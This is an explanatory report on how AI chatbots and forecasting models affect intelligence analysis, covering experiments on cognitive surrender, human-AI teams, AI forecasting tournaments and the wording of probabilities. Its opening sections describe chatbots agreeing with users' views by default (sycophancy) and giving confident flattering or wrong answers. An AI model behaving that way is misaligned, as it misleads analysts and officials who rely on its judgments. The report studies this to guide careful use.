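A chatbot can also favour an analyst's view without being asked to. This tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe is called sycophancy. One likely cause is that companies train chatbots to produce the kinds of replies that people rate highly, and people often like to hear that they are right. An analyst can trigger sycophancy just by mentioning a suspicion before asking a neutral question.

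A chatbot's agreement is very weak evidence if it agrees with wrong views almost as often as with correct ones. Suppose a chatbot agrees with the user's view 90 percent of the time when the view is correct and 80 percent of the time when it is wrong. An analyst who is 60 percent sure that an attack is coming should become about 63 percent sure after the chatbot agrees. But an analyst who thinks the chatbot would agree with a wrong view only 20 percent of the time would become about 87 percent sure. A colleague who is 60 percent sure that no attack is coming, and who makes the same mistake, could consult the same chatbot and become 87 percent sure of that. The two would then disagree more than before, though both would feel better informed.

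In experiments reported in a February 2026 Princeton University paper, quoted by Defense One, a popular chatbot's default interactions worked much like "providing people with confirmatory evidence". People became more confident but came no closer to the truth. Because this was the chatbot's default behaviour, an agency can't avoid the problem just by telling its staff not to ask for flattery.

Sycophancy makes a chatbot less objective, in the sense that its answers depend partly on what the user wants to hear. An agency could test for this by asking the same question twice with the same documents, first stating that an attack is coming and then, in a separate conversation, that it isn't. If the conclusion changes, the chatbot's answer depends on what the user said as well as on the evidence.

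Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, told GZERO World that "the US military is aware" of AI's susceptibility to sycophancy. GZERO World also describes operators who increasingly click "accept" without seeing what the machine is surfacing or why. If that is right, awareness among military leaders has not been enough to change how operators use these systems.

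### True fragments and a false conclusion

A chatbot can also connect accurate pieces of information wrongly. This error is harder to spot than an invented fact, because an analyst who checks the sources will find that they exist and contain what the chatbot reported.

Imagine that a satellite photograph shows a field hospital near a border, a supply record shows blood going to the same region, and an intercepted call mentions "Thursday". The chatbot's summary is that the army has stocked a field hospital for an attack on Thursday. Each report is 90 percent likely to be accurate. The conclusion also requires that the blood was for that hospital, which has a 50 percent chance, and that "Thursday" referred to an attack, which has a 10 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that the whole account is right is

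0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.036, or about 4 percent

A careful analyst might check all three reports and confirm them. That would raise the probability only to 5 percent, because most of the doubt is about how the reports are connected. The summary states those connections in a few ordinary words, and the analyst has no source to check for them.

People can mistakenly confirm what they already believe without a chatbot's help, partly because, as Woocher points out, an event seems more likely once somebody has imagined it in detail. A chatbot can produce that detailed story in seconds, from more sources than a person would have read. In the Chinese ship incident, according to Dnews' *CNN*, a chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. One incident can't show how often this happens, and the frequency is hard to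 measure because somebody has to judge every inference as well as every fact.

### The Wharton experiments

Whether such errors matter depends on whether users catch them, which Shaw and Nave (2026) tested at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as distinct from deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator. Their preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three experiments, which together with a small additional online sample had 1,372 participants.

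Participants answered seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

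In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened for just over half the puzzles. When they opened it, they gave its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong.

That second figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because some would have made the same mistake without it. People without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with access got 31.5 percent right when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles for which they never opened it. If they did as well as the first group on the puzzles for which they didn't open it, they got about 19 percent right on the ones for which they did. The wrong advice would then have lowered their score on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points. This is a rough estimate, since the people who chose to open the chatbot may have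 been worse at puzzles to begin with.

The chatbot raised confidence more than accuracy. People with access to it rated their confidence at 77.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for those without. Their accuracy was about 51 percent, compared with about 46 percent, averaging the puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

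In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and they were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. Defense One reports that users in this research relied on the AI "even when they know it's wrong", but the experiments don't show that. It seems more likely that they didn't notice the errors, which is a worse problem for an agency that relies on its analysts to catch them.

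The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of correct answers from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. People who opened the chatbot were no more likely to follow its wrong advice with the limit (72.3 percent of the time) than without it (74.6 percent). The limit mostly hurt those who tried to do better than the chatbot. In Shaw and Nave's combined analysis, people under time pressure who had opened a faulty chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one only 6.2 percent of the time. They rejected it and were still wrong more than twice as often.

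A hurried person may still have good reason to use the chatbot. Under the time limit, those who opened it at least twice got 71.3 percent of the puzzles right when it was correct and 12.1 percent when it wasn't. At these rates, a chatbot would need to be right only about 35 percent of the time for its users to match the 32.6 percent that people got right alone. A watch officer with only minutes to decide might therefore do better on average with a poor chatbot than with none, while making some bad mistakes he would have avoided alone.

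In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

| Condition in the third experiment | Right without the chatbot | Right when the chatbot was right | Right when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

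Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people who opened the chatbot rejected its wrong answers, from 20.0 to 42.3 percent, but these people still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. This matters because an agency can reward accuracy but can't tell an analyst within seconds whether a warning was right.

Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people tend to think of first, which makes the study unusually relevant to confirmation bias. A participant who already had "10 cents" in mind would have seen the chatbot confirm it and give reasons. But the researchers didn't record first answers, so nobody can tell how many participants had theirs confirmed and how many changed their minds. Participants could also check the puzzle answers for themselves, as with the aircraft in the West Point study, which is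 rarely possible with intelligence questions.

### When every agency asks the same model

Intelligence organisations normally guard against one analyst's mistake by asking another office, but this helps less if both offices consult the same chatbot. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article whose author expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services to rely on the same underlying models. The author warns of "synthetic consensus", in which assessments appear to confirm one another but come partly from the same machinery and materials.

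Separate software contracts would not necessarily prevent this. A former senior US official told Dnews that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products with cosmetic changes. Two agencies could therefore use chatbots that have different names and security markings but run on nearly the same model.

The Wharton results give an idea of how a shared chatbot spreads an error. Suppose a chatbot gives three analysts the same wrong answer to a question, and each follows it 79.8 percent of the time. If each decides independently whether to follow it, all three will report that answer about half the time. Three people working alone, each wrong 54.2 percent of the time as in the first experiment, would all be wrong about 16 percent of the time if their errors were independent. People tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so the true gap is probably smaller, but a supervisor who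 saw three matching reports could not tell whether the analysts had worked alone or followed the same chatbot.

Statisticians describe the loss with a correlation, r, between the errors of different estimates. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they are identical. When n equally good estimates have the same correlation with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

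n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.6, five agencies provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones. Adding more agencies hardly helps, because even a hundred would provide less information than two independent ones.

Using models from different companies would help if the models made different mistakes. To check this, an agency should count how often two models are both wrong. Their overall rate of agreement is a poor test, because two good models agree mostly when both are right. If each model errs on 20 percent of questions and the errors are independent, both will err on 4 percent. If both err on 12 percent, the correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5. The HeadTopics summary gives no such figures, so it offers a reason to measure the problem but doesn't show how large it is. A correlation of zero seems unlikely, because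 models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and agencies would give them many of the same intelligence reports.

Analysts also share errors without chatbots, as Israeli intelligence did when it reached a false consensus in 1973. A fair test of a common model would compare how much analysts' errors overlap when they use it with how much they overlap already. Grabo observed that a scattered minority of analysts often came closest to the truth. A common model could cause such dissent to be lost, since those analysts might have abandoned their view if a chatbot had given each of them a fluent argument for the majority's.

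### Telling the chatbot to argue against the analyst

Chatbots could also widen the analysis. A proposal summarised by HeadTopics would use AI as a "benevolent antagonist" that produces the strongest competing explanations, separates facts from inferences and shows how uncertain the evidence is. In the field hospital example, it might suggest an earthquake drill as an explanation and point out that nothing connects the blood to the hospital.

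A chatbot can produce an opposing case for every assessment, including the routine ones that no colleague has time to challenge. It also can't be punished for dissent, unlike the Israeli officer who received a reprimand for predicting a Syrian attack. And it would help analysts meet their existing duty to consider contrary information.

Experience with human devil's advocates is less encouraging. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack took Israel by surprise. One failure doesn't prove that the unit was useless, but it shows that an organisation can assign people to dissent and still be wrong. Readers may discount an objection if they know someone was ordered to make it, and a chatbot that objects to everything would be even easier to discount.

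The proposal in HeadTopics offers an argument but no experiment. Shaw and Nave's theory allows that an AI's answer may make people think harder when it conflicts with what they expected. But their experiments don't test an antagonistic chatbot, because the one they used defended one answer to each puzzle and never argued against the participant's own. The third experiment does show that people can learn to reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, at least when they are paid and get immediate feedback.

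A proper test would need cases where the analyst's first view is right as well as cases where it is wrong. Suppose analysts are right in 80 of 100 assessments, and a chatbot then argues against all 100. It persuades them to drop 40 percent of their wrong conclusions, which corrects eight, and 15 percent of their right ones, which introduces 12 errors. They end up with 76 correct assessments instead of 80. An experiment that used only mistaken first views would have shown only the eight corrections and made the chatbot look successful. In warning work, some of the 12 correct conclusions that analysts dropped could be predictions of an attack.

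Telling a chatbot to argue the opposite also produces a one-sided search, just in the other direction. If an analyst asks it to show that Moore's suspicious house is an ordinary family home, it might return another 15,000 items. A black pickup truck could be parked outside either kind of house, so the analyst would learn more by asking what people would see at a militia's house but not at a family's, and then finding out whether anyone has looked for it.

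## Whether analysts and machines judge better together

In the last example, analysts got 76 assessments right with an argumentative chatbot and would have got 80 right without it. A more useful machine would raise their score, but that alone wouldn't show that analysts and the machine should work together, because the machine might score even higher on its own.

### Two tests of a team

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of success. Human augmentation means a person with a machine does better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy means the two together do better than either alone.

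Suppose an analyst and a machine each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about whether violence will rise in a district. The analyst gets 60 right and the machine 80. Both are right on 50 and wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40, of which the machine gets 30 right and the analyst 10. The team's score depends on how the analyst settles those disagreements.

| How the analyst settles the 40 disagreements | Team's correct answers, of 100 |
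|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 60 |
| Tosses a coin | 70 on average |
| Always follows the machine | 80 |
| Picks the right side 33 times | 83 |
| Picks the right side every time | 90 |

The coin-tosser achieves augmentation without synergy, because 70 right answers is more than the analyst's 60 alone but fewer than the machine's 80 alone. A manager who knew only the analyst's earlier score would be pleased with the 70.

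Synergy is possible only if the analyst is right on some questions that the machine gets wrong. If the machine had also been right on every question the analyst got right, no way of settling disagreements could have raised the score above 80. The analyst must also know when to trust the machine. An analyst who always followed it would settle 75 percent of the disagreements correctly, so the analyst has to pick the right side more often than that to add anything.

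An agency can average numerical estimates without deciding whether to trust the analyst or the model. If the analyst expects 40 deaths in a month, the model forecasts 80 and 60 people die, the average is exactly right. If they had instead predicted 80 and 100, the average of 90 would have been less accurate than the analyst's estimate of 80. Averaging helps only if the analyst and the model make different errors, preferably in opposite directions.

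Augmentation may be enough where law or policy requires a person to decide. Even then, an agency should test the machine alone, because otherwise it can't know how much accuracy it gives up for human control.

### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For augmentation, which compares people with AI to people alone, the average g was 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. For synergy, which compares the team to whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, the average was −0.23, so the teams generally did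 worse.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. They found the same pattern, although only 171 of the comparisons also included a score for the AI working alone.

| Comparison | Experiments published 2020–2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
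|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. The two reviews have almost no studies in common, which makes their agreement more convincing. But AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

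The synergy figures may also slightly understate how well people and AI perform together. If people and an AI would each get 70 percent of a task right in the long run, but chance moves each measured score by about three points, the higher of the two scores will average nearly 72 percent. A team that also gets 70 percent right in the long run will therefore seem worse than its better member, although it is just as good. This effect could explain part of a small average loss, but it matters much less when one side is clearly better.

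In one set of experiments in the older review, an AI was 73 percent accurate at two tasks, identifying fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. People alone were 55 percent accurate on the hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69 percent, still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate and reached 90 percent with the AI, so only this task showed synergy, meaning that the combination beat both the people and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

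The same pattern appeared across the older experiments. The average g for synergy was 0.46 where people were better than the AI alone and −0.54 where the AI was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is how most agencies would want an analyst to use a forecast. If machines continue to improve, this arrangement may keep helping analysts while losing more and more of the machine's accuracy.

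Dividing the work might avoid some of that loss. Only three of the older experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 review, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation and more synergy, but they may have differed in other ways, so the division may not have caused the improvement. The older review found that AI explanations made no significant difference, while the newer one found more augmentation when the AI provided them.

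These averages cover many kinds of task and several measures of success. The 2026 review excluded papers that measured only how people felt about using AI, but it combined accuracy with speed and creative quality. Writing the same assessment in half the time would therefore count as a success, even though its warning would be no more accurate.

### The hybrid forecasting competition

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had already tested human-machine teams at forecasting world events. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC)* justifies the programme on the grounds that people may be biased and can cover only a limited number of questions, while statistical models can cover more but often do badly on unusual or newly emerging issues.

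*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of one such system, SAGE, from April to November 2019. The 1,085 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They forecast 398 events and quantities, including battle deaths, election results, flu cases and oil prices.

About half the participants formed a control group, which used a separate website with no charts or machine forecasts. The researchers randomly divided the other 547 into three groups. One group saw only historical data, another saw the data and a statistical model's forecast, and the third saw both and could adjust the model. The model mainly extended past trends, and its forecasts were available for only 177 questions.

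The best SAGE method, which combined human and machine forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10 percent better than the 0.3398 of the best method that used only the control group's forecasts. But about 97 percent of that improvement remained when the researchers left out the machine's own forecasts and pooled all the participants' forecasts with SAGE's weighting method. Some of those participants had seen the machine's forecasts, so the machine may have contributed through them. Even so, much of the improvement came from pooling more people's forecasts and weighting them better.

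Benjamin and colleagues also examined the questions for which their strongest model was available. On these questions, pooled forecasts from people who could see a model's forecast were 6 percent better than those from people who couldn't. Adding the model's forecasts to the pool improved the score by another two or three percent. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own.

The models alone did better than the average person and slightly worse than the best pool of human forecasts. Adding the models to that pool seems to have improved it, so people and models together probably did slightly better than either alone. The models and the crowd did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores, so each could make up for some of the other's errors.

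Knowing when to trust the models was harder. Near the end of the trial, the researchers trained a program to predict which of the models' forecasts would beat the crowd. Given one forecast that beat the crowd and one that didn't, the program would rank them correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An analyst with only a few past forecasts to go on could hardly expect to do better. SAGE's best method instead weighted a machine forecast as equal to those of eight average forecasters on questions with a clear data series, and four on other questions.

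Seeing the model's forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. Accuracy also varied more among people who saw the forecasts (a standard deviation of 1.14 in standardised scores) than among those who saw only data (0.99). Some people apparently used the model well while others did worse with it, although chance could also have contributed.

Machines may help an agency most on questions that few people have time for. When the researchers deleted some of the human forecasts at random, the pool lost less accuracy if it included the models. In another simulation, they removed the worst forecasters and limited the number of forecasts on popular questions once people agreed. This cut the number of forecasts by 62 percent and slightly improved accuracy. A warning agency should be careful about shifting analysts away from a question because they agree. Before the 1973 war, Israeli analysts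 largely agreed that an attack was unlikely, and reassigning some of them to other countries would have left even fewer people to notice the mistake.

### Language models and skilled forecasters

The models in SAGE could not discuss a question with the person answering it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 participants could consult a language model while answering six forecasting questions. One assistant gave advice in the style of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Another was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

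People who used either of the newer assistants were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than the control group. This is a large gain, but it is based on six questions, one of which had an unusually strong effect on the result. The control group also had some AI help, so the figures don't measure the gain over working alone.

Language models have since become much better forecasters on their own. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares teams of ten AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

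100 × ln(p<sub>AI</sub> / p<sub>professionals</sub>)

where p is the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows what each score would mean if the professionals had given the actual outcome a probability of 50 percent.

| Season | AI team's average score | AI team's equivalent probability |
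|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. The choice of program matters too, because a team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten. An agency that buys an ordinary chatbot shouldn't assume it will forecast as well as a tournament's top programs.

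The best machines also performed close to the level of the best people in other contests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI forecasters took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

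ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it uses statistics to compare their old results with new AI results on different questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that people and AI are no longer competing live. The Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because people and machines answer the same new questions.

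Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects their combined estimate. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, calculated that no human or machine entrant had reliably beaten the market price it received with the question. A program could therefore do well just by staying close to that price. A warning analyst watching a small, quiet country may have no such price.

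A tie across a whole tournament also doesn't show that machines and people predict war equally well. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) based the spring comparison on 99 questions from a tournament that covered geopolitics and nuclear risk, but also sport, the economy and car deliveries. As in the VIEWS challenge, a forecaster could miss a new war and still score well overall.

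Officials also ask what will happen if they act, for example, whether sending troops to a border would make an attack more likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind. Experts interviewed for the article thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters.

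The human forecasters in these contests may themselves have used AI. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If some of the professionals on Metaculus did so, their results would overstate what people can do alone. Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) for combining superforecasters with AI. For the combination to outperform both, the two must make different errors, and equal average scores don't show whether they do.

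### From forecasters to working analysts

Unlike warning analysts, professional forecasters practise on questions with clear deadlines and regularly learn whether they were right. The people in the SAGE trial were even less like analysts. They received $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, with prizes for the most accurate.

Analysts might benefit more than those recruits, since online workers generally gained less from AI than other participants in the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. But the national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Expertise might help analysts recognise bad forecasts, or it might only make them more confident in rejecting good ones.

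Analysts may also have secret reports that a public forecasting program lacks. An intercepted order or a source in a ministry could make them right on questions that the machine gets wrong. That would favour synergy, provided the reports were accurate and the analysts recognised how much the reports added to the public evidence. Giving the machine the same reports might improve its own forecasts but would remove some of the analysts' advantage.

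An agency could test its own analysts by recording three probabilities for each question: the analyst's estimate before seeing the machine's, the machine's estimate, and the analyst's final estimate. Once the outcomes are known, the agency could check whether the final estimates were more accurate than the analysts' first ones (augmentation), and whether they were more accurate than both the first ones and the machine's (synergy). The agency should record time and satisfaction separately. An analyst might like a tool because it finds documents quickly, even if its forecasts make the final estimate worse.

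Such a test would need many questions, most of them about events more common than the outbreak of war. Analysts could forecast monthly troop movements, protests or cabinet resignations. The results would show how well they combine their judgment with a machine's on those subjects. A good record on protests would be weaker evidence of how well they would forecast a surprise attack with the machine's help.

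Training may also help. In the SAGE trial, people who took a session of about 30 minutes on probability and on how far to trust models later made forecasts that were 0.56 standard deviations better than those of people who had read popular articles about forecasting. The session taught both subjects together, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from learning to use machine advice.

### Less bias or less inconsistency

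Estimates can improve because people stop erring in the same direction or because their estimates become less scattered. Both effects can look the same in an overall accuracy score, so a better score doesn't prove that a machine has corrected a bias.

Suppose the evidence supports a 10 percent chance of a coup, but five analysts neglect the base rate and estimate 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Their average, 30 percent, is 20 points too high. A machine then gives them a forecast, and each analyst moves halfway towards it. The average squared error in the last column combines the effects of bias and scatter.

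| Machine's forecast | Analysts' estimates | Average | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30% | 600 |
| 30% | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 30% | 450 |
| 10% | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 20% | 150 |

The forecast of 30 percent reduces the error by a quarter without reducing the bias. The analysts agree more closely, but on average they still overestimate the risk by 20 points. Only the forecast of 10 percent reduces the bias. To tell these cases apart, researchers must measure the direction of people's errors before and after the advice.

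The hybrid competition provides better evidence about inconsistency than about bias. SAGE's designers wanted a common benchmark to reduce random error and extreme estimates. They cite earlier research in which showing people a series of past data improved their forecasts by reducing random error. They called it "an open question" whether people who see machine forecasts keep their old biases or develop new ones.

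SAGE corrected one named bias, overconfidence, by applying a formula to forecasts people had already submitted. If someone's 90 percent forecasts come true only 75 percent of the time, a program can lower the next one without changing that person's mind. The researchers made individual forecasts less extreme this way. They also made the crowd's pooled forecast more extreme, because averages tend to be too cautious, and found that a light adjustment worked best.

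A correction like this needs a record of how someone's forecasts have turned out. SAGE's participants made an average of 134 forecasts each, on questions that all closed within eight months. An analyst who has given five warnings of war in a career has no comparable record. A formula based on that analyst's more ordinary forecasts might help, but the analyst could be overconfident about elections and too cautious about war.

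The trial by Schoenegger and colleagues also gives little evidence that machine advice corrects base-rate neglect. Even the assistant designed to neglect base rates made people more accurate, which would be surprising if the better assistant had worked mainly by correcting that bias. Perhaps both assistants supplied useful facts or made people think longer about the questions.

The quality of the advice may have mattered. Without the one unusual question, the better assistant improved accuracy by 41 percent and the overconfident one by 29 percent. But this comparison was exploratory and included only five questions. Even a reliable difference in accuracy wouldn't show whether people had started to use base rates. Researchers could test that by changing the base rate in otherwise identical questions and measuring how much people's estimates change.

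## How decision-makers read a probability

An analyst who has reached a better estimate with a machine's help still has to explain it to someone who wasn't involved in the analysis. Intelligence agencies usually state likelihood in words, and readers disagree about what the words mean. Numbers are clearer, but using them can change what officials decide and how analysts make judgments.

### Putting odds into words

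In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the intelligence agencies for senior officials, called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, said about 65 percent. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

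Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meaning of such terms. They first gave each of 11 phrases its own odds, but these distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five levels. Directive 203, the US standard for analysis, now has seven. The table pairs each of the directive's terms with the nearest one in Kent's chart.

| Term in Directive 203 | Range | Kent's nearest term | Kent's range |
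|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | – | – |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | – | – |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

A 90 percent chance was "almost certain" to Kent but is only "very likely" under the directive. A reader who has learned one scale can misread a report that follows the other.

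Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", accused him of giving language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would take only a general impression from a report, however careful its wording. Kent admitted some truth in this. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other terms. More recently, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested scales based on evidence of how people understand the terms. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones of the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence. Better words would help, but each would still cover a range of odds.

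### A tenfold rise that leaves the wording unchanged

Suppose a model raises its estimate of the chance of civil war breaking out in a country this year from 0.3 to 3 percent. An analyst who follows the directive would write "almost no chance" both times, although strictly the scale's lowest band starts at 1 percent. The minister would see no change. If the estimate had instead risen from 44 to 46 percent, the analyst would have changed the wording from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance", although the risk had barely changed.

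If the risk of war rises from 0.3 to 3 percent, the relative increase is tenfold and the absolute increase is 2.7 percentage points. Among 1,000 countries in the same position, war would break out in 30 instead of three. Either figure can mislead on its own. "Ten times the risk" also describes a rise from 0.003 to 0.03 percent, which hardly any government would act on. An increase of 2.7 points could also be a rise from 50 to 52.7 percent, which would rarely change a decision.

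Each precaution is justified once the probability reaches its threshold. In the earlier example, the thresholds were 1 percent for updating an evacuation list and 30 percent for sending a battalion, so the rise to 3 percent justifies updating the list but not sending the battalion. A minister who reads "almost no chance" both before and after the rise will probably do neither.

The period matters too. If the risk is 3 percent a month and stays there, and the months are independent, the chance of war within a year is

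1 − 0.97<sup>12</sup> = 0.31, or 31 percent

An analyst could therefore correctly rate the same danger "almost no chance" for this month and "unlikely", two bands higher, for this year.

The directive partly remedies this by requiring analysts to give particular attention to alternatives when an unlikely event could have a large impact, and to explain how a major judgment differs from the previous one. An analyst could meet both requirements by writing that the estimate has risen from 3 in 1,000 to 30 in 1,000 and explaining why. The explanation matters when the estimate comes from a model, because it may have risen only because the developers changed the data or the formula, not because anything changed in the country.

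### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood describes how probable an event is, while confidence describes how strong the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. A person can say with great confidence that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The same person might also give a 50 percent chance that an unfamiliar general will resign by the summer, but with almost no confidence.

A sentence such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" mixes confidence with likelihood, and a hurried reader may remember only "high confidence" and "attack". ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction is part of the history behind the rules. It used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring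 reviews of how well intelligence products express uncertainty, and the 2007 version of the directive told analysts to explain their level of confidence.

In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) think a statement of confidence is most useful when it tells a leader how far a probability estimate might move if new information arrived. The leader can then use the probability to choose between actions and the confidence to decide whether to act now or wait.

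This distinction is easy to miss in a statistical forecast. A model might give 3 percent for a country full of reporters and also for one that no reporter can enter. The second figure could rise sharply as soon as a diplomat got in and described what was happening. So an analyst who knows where the reporting is thin has to add the confidence level.

### Officials who saw numbers instead of words

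The Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, but in 2015 it told its analysts not to use them to express likelihood. Opponents of numerical estimates fear that leaders will see "65 percent" as more scientific than it is and be tempted to act on weak evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this fear on 407 national security officials at two advanced military schools, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel. They gave the same tests to about 3,000 members of the public recruited online.

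In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some read the risks in words and others as percentages. In one version of the rescue, analysts thought it "likely" (65 percent) that the hostages were in a compound in Syria. If they were, it was "very likely" (80 percent) that special forces could bring them out alive. Participants rated their support for the mission from one to seven, and how much they wanted to wait for more information.

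| Participants | Scenario | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All scenarios | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 208 officials | Rescue, version above | −0.92 |
| 199 other officials | Rescue, version above | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All scenarios | −0.45 |

Numbers did not make people more eager to act. They reduced support among the public overall, but the evidence that they reduced it among officials comes from one version of one scenario, the rescue. The first group of officials read nine versions, so one significant result could easily have occurred by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rescue result, however, because the second group's average support also fell, from 5.33 to 4.52, and its wish to wait for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Participants who saw numbers felt slightly more confident in their decisions,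 but the difference was not significant.

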